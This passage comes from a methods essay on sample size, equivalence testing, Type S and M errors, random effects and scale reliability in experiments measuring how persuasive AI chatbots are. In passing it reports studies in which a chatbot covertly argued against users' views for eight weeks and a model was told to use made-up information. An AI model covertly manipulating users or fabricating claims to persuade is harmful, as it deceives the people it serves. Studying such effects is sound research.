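Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as Prolific's participant pool, the timetable and the budget allowed, rather than basing their sample size on a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, which was plenty for comparing AI with humans but too few for the coaching question. To detect a 1-percentage-point effect with 80% power, they would have needed about 4,800 conversations in each group, or about 113 per returning debater instead of 25.

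After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 pp of persuasion. If that held for human debaters, coaching should have added about 0.5 pp, and the experiment had 10% power to detect a gain of that size. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing different prompts given to chatbots, so it may not apply to human debaters. Still, it suggests that an experiment of this size was likely to find no significant gain even if the coaching helped.

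A second estimate from the same data shows how imprecise the estimated gain from coaching is. AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 pp before coaching to 4.1 pp after it, which would put the gain at 1.9 pp, nearly twice the direct estimate. If the two leads are independent, the interval for this second estimate runs from about −0.2 to 4.0 pp.

### A field experiment with a much smaller effect

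In the conversations discussed so far, the chatbot set out to persuade from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

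Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation.

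Effects in standard deviations fit easily into the sample-size formula, because $\sigma$ is then 1. Suppose that extra inference compute made each kind of persuasion 10% more effective:

| Kind of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) | 10% improvement | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.036 | 12,000 |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 0.0034 | 1.4 million |

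These numbers don't adjust for starting attitudes. Doing so would reduce both, and if it helped both equally, their ratio would stay at about 112. The overt effect is 10.6 times as large as the stealth effect, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Even if extra compute doubled the stealth effect, detecting the change would take about 13,600 people per group. Two groups of that size would total more than eight times Kalla's whole sample.

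Almost no research budget could therefore cover a test of inference compute in everyday use. Overt conversations are better for detecting a difference between two compute settings, though they provide less evidence about how much chatbots influence people in daily life. If an experiment of Kalla's size found no difference between two stealth chatbots, the result would provide almost no evidence about the effect of compute.

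The experiment is much more informative about the size of the stealth effect itself. With three equal groups and no adjustment, the standard error would be about 0.044 standard deviations, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. That interval includes zero, but its upper end is well below the overt conversation's effect of 0.36.

### What a non-significant result rules out

Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. The confidence interval is a better guide. For example, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new £1 bonus. AI's advantage over professional canvassers was then 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, compared with 14.7 pence straight after the conversation. The later result is not significant,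 but its interval makes it unlikely that much more than a third of the original advantage survived.

An interval can also rule out all but a small benefit while still including a larger harm. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its persuasive effect changed by −0.73 pp (p = .157). The implied interval runs from about −1.7 to 0.3 pp, so the instruction probably didn't raise the effect by more than a fraction of a point, but it could have lowered it by almost two points.

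An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Researchers first state the smallest difference that would matter, $\Delta$. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is $+\Delta$ or more and the other against $-\Delta$ or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any difference is smaller than $\Delta$. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

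If the smallest effect that matters is 1 pp, about a tenth of a typical persuasive effect in these conversations, the second best-of-k experiment passes the test. Its estimate of −0.08 pp is 2.2 standard errors below +1 (p = .014) and 1.9 standard errors above −1 (p = .031). The table applies the same test to the other results and to a training method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried on the open models. The models learned to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, which added 0.26 pp (p = .230).

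| Comparison | Estimate (pp) | 90% interval (pp) | Significantly different from zero? | Smaller than 1 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k, commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 | −0.9 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Best-of-k, commercial models, third experiment | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| Best-of-k, commercial models, combined | 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.98 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Imitation training, open models | 0.26 | −0.1 to 0.6 | No | Yes |
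| Coaching of debaters | 1.0 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | Not shown |

The coaching result and the second best-of-k result are non-significant, but only the second best-of-k result rules out a gain of 1 percentage point. It doesn't rule out a gain of half a point, which is roughly what doubling a model's training compute would add. The combined best-of-k result shows that a gain can be real and still be smaller than the chosen threshold.

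The upper end of the second experiment's 90% interval is 0.73, just below the third experiment's estimate of 0.80. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 0.80 estimate also has error. The direct comparison of the two experiments accounts for both errors.

The answer depends heavily on $\Delta$, so researchers need to choose it before they see the data. Otherwise they can pick whichever threshold gives the conclusion they want. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose it. For inference compute, cost would be one sensible basis. A campaign that pays ten times as much per conversation might need a gain of at least 1 pp to justify the cost. A safety researcher might care about smaller gains, because they can add up across several sources.

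Showing that no meaningful gain exists takes slightly more people than detecting one. If the true difference is exactly zero, an equivalence test has 80% power with

$$n \approx 17.1\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people per group. With a standard deviation of 16 pp, that is about 4,400 for a threshold of 1 pp and 17,500 for a threshold of 0.5 pp. If the true gain is small but not zero, the test needs more. For a true gain of 0.3 pp and a threshold of 1 pp, the number rises to about 6,500.

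### Why significant results from weak experiments mislead

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the invented experiment with 500 people per group, the difference between two chatbots had a standard error of 1 pp, so an estimate had to reach about 2 pp to be significant. If the true gain is 0.5 pp, every significant estimate in the right direction must be at least about four times the true gain.

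Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named the two errors that follow. A Type M error, for magnitude, is the factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the true effect on average. A Type S error, for sign, is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. These are the values for an experiment with a standard error of 1 pp:

| True gain | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration | Wrong sign |
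|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 pp | 5% | 2.3 pp | 12 times | 28% |
| 0.5 pp | 8% | 2.4 pp | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 pp | 17% | 2.5 pp | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2 pp | 52% | 2.8 pp | 1.4 times | almost never |
| 2.8 pp | 80% | 3.2 pp | 1.1 times | almost never |

The average size of a significant estimate barely changes between the first row and the third, although the true gain grows fivefold. In an experiment with low power, the significance threshold largely determines the size of the published effect. Someone who sees a significant gain of 2.4 pp can't tell from that number whether the true gain is 1 pp or close to zero.

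*Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings* (2016) finds that significant results are very unlikely to have the wrong sign once power exceeds 30%, but they can still exaggerate the effect substantially. In a worked example with 13% power from *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 3.11 and have the wrong sign 2% of the time. Both errors also affect AI benchmarks that involve no human participants. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculated them for comparisons of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, and found that they grow when the test is smaller or the classifiers are closer in accuracy.

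Gelman and Carlin recommend making these calculations after collecting data as well as before. The results depend on the assumed true effect, and the University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* notes that researchers often assume too large an effect. Using the experiment's own significant estimate repeats that mistake, because the estimate is probably exaggerated. A plausible value from elsewhere is better, such as the 0.5 pp predicted from the debaters' extra claims. At that value, a significant coaching result would have overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7 on average, and about one in 22 such results would have had the wrong sign.

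The method has critics, and Gelman, one of its inventors, wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use the calculations himself, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how forcefully the original paper recommends them. Gelman's objection has some merit for a single published result, where a confidence interval already shows the uncertainty. The calculations are more useful for judging a collection of results that authors, journals or news reports have selected because they were significant.

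The best-of-k results illustrate the risk. If the true gain for commercial models is 0.63 pp, the second experiment needed an estimate of at least 0.96 pp to find a significant gain, and its significant estimates would have averaged about 1.26 pp, twice the true gain. The third experiment had enough statistical power that its significant estimates would be only about 16% too high on average, so its estimate of 0.80 pp may be slightly too high. The combined estimate is a better guide because it includes the flat result. Singling out the model with the largest gain creates the same bias. GPT-4.5 gained the most in the third experiment, 1.27 pp, but had gained only 0.06 pp in the second.

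## Variation across messages, issues and models

The sample-size formulas above account only for random variation among participants. But an experiment also tests a limited number of messages, issues and models, and a different selection could have produced a different result.

Suppose a researcher asks two chatbots, A and B, for one message each about net zero and shows each message to 100,000 people. B's message turns out to be 2 pp more persuasive. She now knows almost exactly how those two texts compare, but B's message may, by chance, have been better than its usual ones. If she asked both chatbots for another message, A's might be more persuasive. Showing the same two texts to another 100,000 people wouldn't tell her which chatbot is generally more persuasive.

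### Random effects

Statisticians handle this problem with random effects, which treat messages as a sample from a larger set, as a survey treats its participants. Each message has its own true effect, above or below the average for the model that wrote it. The analysis estimates how much these true effects vary, and can do the same for issues.

Suppose that two models each write $m$ messages, spread over the same $I$ issues, and that $n$ people read each model's messages. The squared standard error of the difference between the models is roughly

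$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\tau_{\text{message}}^2}{m} + \frac{\tau_{\text{issue}}^2}{I}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of people's attitudes, $\tau_{\text{message}}$ is the spread of true effects among one model's messages, and $\tau_{\text{issue}}$ is how much the true gap between the two models varies from issue to issue. Only the first term contains $n$, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows, while the other two do not change.

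### Thirty messages per model

In the 2024 study of single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues had each model write three messages on each of the ten issues, or 30 per model. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp (interval 2.86 to 3.98), which is large compared with an average effect of 5.77 pp.

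With unlimited readers, and ignoring the issue term for now, the standard error of a difference between two models would be

$$3.42 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{30}} \approx 0.88 \text{ pp},$$

and the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 × 0.88, or about 2.5 pp. If the true gap were 1 pp, the power could never rise above about 20%, even if every adult in the United States took part.

The next table adds a realistic number of readers. About 2,400 people read messages from each of the study's four largest models. The table omits $I$ and sets $\sigma$ to an illustrative 25 points, because the study didn't measure attitudes beforehand and so couldn't adjust for them.

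| Design | People per model | Messages per model | Standard error (pp) | Minimum detectable effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual size | 2,400 | 30 | 1.14 | 3.2 |
| Twice the people | 4,800 | 30 | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| Twice the messages | 2,400 | 60 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited people | unlimited | 30 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| A new message for each person | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.73 | 2.0 |

Doubling the number of messages costs almost nothing and increases statistical power more than doubling the number of participants. Showing each of the 2,400 participants a different message gives more power than showing 30 messages to an unlimited number of people.

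The 0.88 pp figure assumes that the 30 messages are random draws from everything a model might have written in response to the study's prompts, and that the spread is the same for every model. The weakest models sometimes wrote incoherent or off-topic text, so the leading models' messages probably vary less. With a spread of 2 pp instead of 3.42, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.4 pp. The 3.42 may also include some differences in how well particular models argue particular issues. If so, 0.88 is too high for a comparison on these ten issues and too low for a claim about political issues in general.

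An analysis that ignores variation between messages will produce too many false positives. At the study's size, it would find a significant difference between two equally persuasive models about 21% of the time, instead of 5%. With ten times as many readers, that rate would rise to about 62%, because the experiment would measure chance differences between the two sets of 30 messages more precisely.

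Hackenburg and colleagues included message-level variation in their main analysis of model size, but left it out of an exploratory analysis that supports a ceiling, where an S-shaped curve that flattens for the largest models fitted better than the logarithmic curve. Going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add 1.25 pp on the S-shaped curve, but 5.8 pp at the main analysis's logarithmic slope.

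The S-shaped curve scored 9.4 points better on AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Many researchers would consider that difference substantial, but it is probably exaggerated because the calculation treated everyone who read the same message as independent evidence. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the other models' results, the two curves had nearly equal errors of 1.40 and 1.47.

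### Ten issues

The benefit of model size also varied between issues. The average gain was 1.26 pp per unit of log size, with a standard deviation across issues of 0.87 pp. With only ten issues, this variation contributes about 0.87/√10 = 0.28 pp to the standard error of the slope. The published interval implies a total standard error of 0.31 pp, so variation between issues accounts for more than three quarters of the sampling variance. Recruiting another 26,000 people to read about the same ten issues would barely have narrowed the interval.

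It is unclear whether increasing model size raises persuasiveness more on issues where people are easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found a large average effect and a steep slope with model size for veterans' healthcare, and a small effect and a flatter slope for affirmative action. They note that the gains might be similar as a proportion of each issue's average effect. The correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope was 0.35, but the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.86. If gains from inference compute are proportional to an issue's average effect, researchers could detect them more easily on issues where persuasion is strong.

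Studies of a single issue are much more exposed to this problem. In the 2024 study, the average persuasive effect varied across issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp. If an experiment tested one randomly chosen issue with a standard error of 1 pp, its 95% interval would contain the average effect across all issues only about 56% of the time. Quadrupling the participants would halve the standard error and reduce that to about 32%, because the narrower interval would still be centred on the estimate for one issue.

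Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) observe in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* that researchers often test a general theory on only one topic. They propose using many randomly drawn topics instead.

### Why new conversations help

The *Science* experiments largely avoid both problems. Each participant had a newly generated conversation, so the number of conversations grew with the number of participants. The standard deviation of about 16 pp estimated earlier includes variation between conversations, and the contribution of that variation to the standard error shrinks as the experiment grows. Hackenburg and colleagues also covered 707 issues. If average effects varied as much between issues as in the 2024 study, the choice of issues would add about 0.09 pp to the standard error, compared with 0.73 pp with ten issues.

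Adding more models to a study is harder because there are only a few leading ones. The third *Science* experiment tested best-of-k selection on only four commercial models, and the estimates of their individual gains are too imprecise to show whether another model would gain a similar amount.

### Seven models and two issues

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, but only two issues. The issues were raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges.

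The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 argued for the tuition policy or against the higher minimum wage. The second, in November, had 6,157 participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argued against whatever position the participant held. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the main analysis reduced their answers to two categories, which lost some precision. An effect of 0.20 means that 20 more people in every 100 ended up on the chatbot's side than in the placebo group.

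In the first experiment, the chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 on the tuition issue, compared with 0.135 for a short campaign video. In the second experiment, the pooled effects were 0.187 for Claude, 0.156 for GPT-5, 0.147 for Gemini and 0.118 for Grok.

Those pooled effects average over a lot of variation. Claude's effect was 0.314 when it argued for the tuition policy and 0.071 when it argued against it, each with a standard error of 0.023. The average of the two, 0.193, has a standard error of 0.121, because two results this far apart are a poor guide to what a third would be.

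Claude did better than Grok in all four combinations of issue and side, so its lead is clearer than these large standard errors suggest. Comparing two persuaders on the same issue and side removes the effect of how hard that side is to argue. Researchers can compare two compute settings in the same way.

### When an average of zero hides opposite effects

Chen and colleagues also randomly assigned each chatbot either a plain instruction to persuade or an "information prompt", which told it to rely on facts and evidence. They copied this prompt from the *Science* experiments, where it was 2.26 pp more persuasive than a plain prompt.

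This time the information prompt had no overall advantage. In the first experiment, the information and plain prompts had effects of 0.196 and 0.210 on tuition, and 0.139 and 0.133 on the minimum wage. In the second, the effects were 0.158 and 0.184 on tuition, and 0.140 and 0.137 on the minimum wage. The results for individual models were less uniform. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming that the estimates in each pair are independent.

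| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 | +0.007 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 | +0.018 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 | −0.044 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.148 | 0.156 | +0.008 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 | +0.029 | −0.12 to 0.18 |
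| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 | −0.023 | −0.14 to 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 | −0.094 | −0.19 to 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 | +0.033 | −0.06 to 0.12 |

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's persuasive effect was about a quarter smaller with the prompt, while the other three models' effects were 0.011 larger on average. The four differences average −0.003, which alone would suggest that the prompt does nothing. A test of whether all four differences are equal gives p ≈ .03.

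In the second experiment, GPT-5's effect fell by nearly half with the information prompt, but the interval for this drop just reaches zero. The second experiment's intervals are too wide for comparing prompts because they include variation between issues and sides, which affected both prompts equally. Comparing the prompts within each combination of issue and side is a better test. GPT-5 was less persuasive with the information prompt in all four combinations, by 0.026 to 0.220. Combining these differences, and allowing for real variation between them, gives a drop of about 0.09, with an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.15. The drop for GPT models is therefore well supported in both experiments.

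The evidence that the prompt helped Claude and Grok is weaker. In the second experiment, Claude did better with it on the minimum wage and slightly worse on tuition, and the combined gain of about 0.03 is within the margin of error. Grok's combined gain was also about 0.03, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.06, but some of the standard errors behind that interval look too small. For example, when Grok argued against the minimum wage, the published standard error is 0.013 for each prompt and 0.016 for both together. Each prompt had only about half of the participants, so its standard error should be larger than the combined one. If the correct standard errors are about 40% larger, Grok's interval includes zero.

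The prompt may still have helped some models. On the full five-point scale in the first experiment, Claude gained 0.089 points and Gemini gained 0.117. Both gains are at least twice their standard errors.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the second experiment's conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the information prompt, GPT-5 cited many more sources and numbers, but it asked participants fewer questions about themselves, hedged more and suggested fewer actions to take. Suggesting actions had the strongest association with attitude change, while citing sources had almost none. These correlations don't establish causation, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced.

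Extra reasoning could have similarly mixed effects. It might help one model choose better arguments and make another hedge more, so an experiment that reported only the average could miss both effects.

### Testing whether a gain differs between models

Researchers could test for such differences by estimating an interaction, which here is the difference between one model's gain from extra compute and another's. This usually takes far more people than testing the average gain. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman explains why it could take 16 times as many.

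Suppose that $N$ people are split equally between two models and two compute settings, with $N/4$ in each of the four groups. The average gain compares two halves of the sample, and the interaction combines four quarters:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

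The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, so it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Reaching the same power therefore takes 4², or 16, times as many people. An experiment with 80% power for the average effect has about 10% power for the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction would be more than three times too large on average.

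The standard error doubles because the groups are equal in size and variance. The assumed size of the interaction is a judgement about the subject, and Gelman's 2023 explanation under the same title shows how much the result depends on it. Here is the same reasoning applied to extra compute, with a standard deviation of 16 pp and 80% power.

| Gain, first model | Gain, second model | Average gain | Interaction | People to detect the average | People to detect the interaction |
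|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 pp | 0.75 pp | 1 pp | 0.5 pp | 8,000 | 128,000 |
| 1.5 pp | 0.5 pp | 1 pp | 1 pp | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 pp | 0 pp | 1 pp | 2 pp | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 pp | −1 pp | 0 pp | 2 pp | no average gain to detect | 8,000 |

The second *Science* experiment resembles the third row, because best-of-k selection clearly helped only the open models. In the last row, the interaction is the only sign that compute matters. Almost no experiment could detect small differences between models that all benefit, as in the first row.

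Gelman warns that it is risky to look for interactions only after finding no average effect. With several models, issues and groups of participants to compare, at least one difference will often be significant by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by specifying in advance the few comparisons they care about.

### Variation between studies

Results also vary between studies. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations and not statistically significant, but about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than random error.

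The studies differed in their models, topics, outcome measures and whether they used conversations or single messages. Hölbling and colleagues tested model, topic area and format separately, and none explained a statistically significant share of the variation. Together the three factors appeared to explain 82% of it, but that analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and the researchers caution that it may be overfitted.

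## Random error in attitude scales

Using many messages and issues reduces the role of chance in what participants read. Chance also affects how they answer, since a passing mood, a hurried reading of the question or a slip of the finger can move a slider by several points.

### What random error does to a difference

Write participant $i$'s answer as

$$Y_i = \theta_i + e_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's true attitude and $e_i$ is random error. The error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true attitude or with which chatbot the person met. On average it cancels out within each group, so the expected gain from a costlier setting B over a cheaper setting A is the same as it would be with perfect measurement:

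$$E[\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A] = \bar{\theta}_B - \bar{\theta}_A$$

Random error increases the spread of the answers because its variance adds to the variance of true attitudes: $\sigma^2 = \sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Reliability is the share of the total variance that reflects real differences between people, $\sigma_\theta^2/\sigma^2$. Suppose answers to one question have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.6. True attitudes then have a standard deviation of 25 × √0.6, or 19.4 points. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a 1 pp gain would require 9,800 people per group with this question and 5,900 with an error-free one.

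Random error shrinks standardised effects because it increases the standard deviation by which the difference is divided. A gain of 1 pp is 0.052 standard deviations of true attitude but only 0.040 standard deviations of the observed answers. The second figure is 0.77 times the first, and this ratio is the square root of the scale's reliability. Hölbling and colleagues pooled standardised effects from studies with different questionnaires, so some of the variation they found between studies could come from differences in reliability.

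Loken and Gelman (2017), in *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, reject many researchers' assumption that noise always makes effects look smaller. Two Replication Index blog posts dispute their essay. *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) objects that it does not clearly separate raw from standardised effects, which random error changes in different ways. *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) uses a simulation to argue that random measurement error does tend to shrink estimates, and that Loken and Gelman confused it with sampling error.

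Much of the disagreement goes away once the quantity is specified. The critics are right about standardised effects, and they would also be right about error in the explanatory variable, for example if the records misstated which chatbot some participants had talked to. But researchers normally know which chatbot each participant talked to, and random error in the outcome doesn't change the expected raw difference. In any single experiment, added error is as likely to raise the estimated gain as to lower it. Loken and Gelman mainly worry about what happens when people then pay attention only to significant results. They explain in Retraction Watch's *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”* (2017) that a significant result from very noisy data is more likely to be an overestimate. This is the Type M error described earlier, and noisy scales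 make it worse by lowering power.

An unreliable scale can easily cause an experiment to fail to detect a gain, but it can't explain a precise estimate in percentage points that is near zero.

### Asking several questions

The simplest remedy is to ask about the same attitude in several ways and average the answers. The true attitude is common to all the answers, while independent errors partly cancel, so the error variance of an average of $k$ questions is $\sigma_e^2/k$. If each question has reliability $R_1$, the average has reliability

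$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86, for a scale of four questions that each have a reliability of 0.6. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to reliability, so using four questions instead of one reduces it by 30%.

| Questions | Reliability | People per group to detect 1 pp | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 9,800 | – |
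| 2 | 0.75 | 7,800 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 7,200 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 6,900 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 6,300 | 36% |

These numbers are for a post-only comparison, in which participants report their attitudes only after the conversation. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third questions, and the saving cannot exceed 40%, however many questions are added.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. A person who agrees with everything makes the same error on every question worded in the same direction. Reversing one of three questions, as the *Science* experiments did, reduces this error, so someone who drags all three sliders to 100 scores 67 instead of 100. The formula also assumes that persuasion shifts the answers to every question equally. If a chatbot talks only about consequences, it might shift answers about consequences more than answers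 about overall support, and averaging the two would then dilute the effect on answers about consequences.

### Adjusting for earlier answers

How much precision researchers gain by adjusting for pre-treatment attitudes depends on $r$, the correlation between answers before and after the conversation. The regression described in the first section leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2_{\text{left}} = \sigma^2 (1 - r^2).$$

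With $r = 0.8$, 36% of the variance remains, and the sample needed to detect a 1 pp effect falls from about 9,800 to 3,500 people per group. With $r = 0.5$, it falls only to 7,400.

The correlation $r$ between the earlier and later answers depends on reliability. If only the persuasion changes true attitudes, and one question has a reliability of 0.6, then $r$ can't exceed 0.6, because neither answer can predict the error in the other. Asking one question before and after therefore reduces the required sample by 36%. Asking four questions only afterwards reduces it by 30%, and asking four both times reduces it by 81%, to about 1,800 people per group. The methods work better together because averaging reduces error in the outcome and also makes the earlier answer a better predictor.

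Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, found a large gain of this sort in a door-to-door canvassing experiment about abortion. Replacing a single question with an index of several raised the correlation between survey waves from an average of 0.5 to 0.9. This reduced the variance left after adjustment from 75% to 19%, enough to cut the required sample by about three quarters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the correlation that much would take nine questions of equal quality. Raising it further, to 0.95, would roughly halve the required sample again.

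A persuasion experiment is unlikely to match the 81% example, because a conversation moves some people much further than others and their answers beforehand can't fully predict these differences. The standard deviation of about 16 points estimated earlier for the *Science* experiments already includes both improvements.

A more obvious way to use the earlier answer is to subtract it and compare the average changes. This simple change score has a variance of

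$$\sigma^2_{\text{change}} = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

when answers are equally spread before and after. Both methods give an unbiased estimate in a randomized experiment, but subtraction is never more precise in this setting:

| Correlation between before and after | Ignoring the earlier answer | Change score | Regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9,800 | 13,700 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 7,400 |
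| 0.8 | 9,800 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| 0.9 | 9,800 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

*People per group to detect a gain of 1 pp with 80% power, for a raw standard deviation of 25 points.*

If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is below 0.5, change scores are noisier than ignoring the earlier answer. Subtracting the earlier answer would be right if the whole starting difference between groups persisted, but part of that difference is error. If group B happens to start 1 pp higher and the correlation is 0.8, we should expect it to finish 0.8 pp higher without any persuasion. Regression removes that 0.8 pp, while a change score removes the full 1 pp.

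### Whether asking first changes the effect

Political scientists long avoided asking participants the same question before and after a treatment. They worried that a participant who first answered 40 might feel obliged to give a similar answer again, or might work out what the study was about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this worry in six studies by comparing designs that ask beforehand with designs that don't. Asking beforehand tended to give the same results with much greater precision, and they encouraged researchers to adopt the practice.

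Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, with six survey experiments on three samples totalling 13,163 American adults. They randomly varied whether people answered the question beforehand. Asking first shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). For example, telling Prolific participants that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale without the earlier question and 6.8 points with it. But in one Prolific experiment, about the location of an opioid clinic, the effect was 76% larger when people answered twice.

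Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most cases. Three of their six experiments showed each person only one treatment, as chatbot studies do. In those three, effects shrank by 21% and the standard error fell by a median of 41%. Together, these changes reduce the required sample by 44%, to (0.59/0.79)² of its original size, which supports the recommendation. Without the shrinkage, the reduction would have been 65%.

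This finding suggests that some published estimates of chatbots' persuasive effects may be too low, because the *Science* experiments and the 2026 contest with human persuaders all measured participants' attitudes before the persuasion attempt. Nobody seems to have tested whether differences between persuaders shrink by the same proportion, but if they do, a true gain of 1 pp would show up as 0.8 pp.

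The cause of the shrinkage is less clear. The shrinkage was much stronger among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, which fits the idea that they remembered their first answer and tried to stay consistent. But people reported this after the treatment, and Jordan and colleagues warn that splitting people by these reports could produce the pattern by itself. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, increased it very slightly.

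The precision gain also depends on keeping participants. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the gain assumes the design doesn't reduce the sample. With a correlation of 0.8, an experiment would have to lose 64% of its participants to cancel the gain. Such a loss is more likely when the first questionnaire comes weeks earlier than when both are in one session. Selective dropout could bias the result well before losses reach that level.

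Researchers could also have each participant talk to the AI at both compute settings, in random order. Comparing people with themselves is very efficient, but the effect of the first conversation may carry over into the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that pooling both periods gives the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two orders.

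This design is poorly suited to persuasion. Suppose both conversations concern net zero, and their effects last and add up. By the end of the second conversation, everyone has talked to both chatbots, so the two groups have the same expected attitude. The full gain appears in the first period and none appears in the second, so the pooled estimate is half the true gain. A preliminary test for carryover offers little protection because, as Liu and Zhang find, it typically has less power than the test of the treatment effect. Using a different issue for the second conversation should remove most of the problem, though participants may still have become tired or suspicious of chatbots.

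### Coarse answers

Some studies measure attitudes finely and then report only whether each person supports the policy. If final attitudes follow a bell curve and the dividing line is at the median, this throws away about 36% of the information. To see why, consider a small gain $\delta$. The curve's height at its centre is $0.40/\sigma$, so the gain pushes a share $0.40\,\delta/\sigma$ of people across the line. A yes-or-no variable split half and half has a standard deviation of 0.5. In standard deviations, the gain is therefore

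$$\frac{0.40\,\delta/\sigma}{0.5} = 0.80\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

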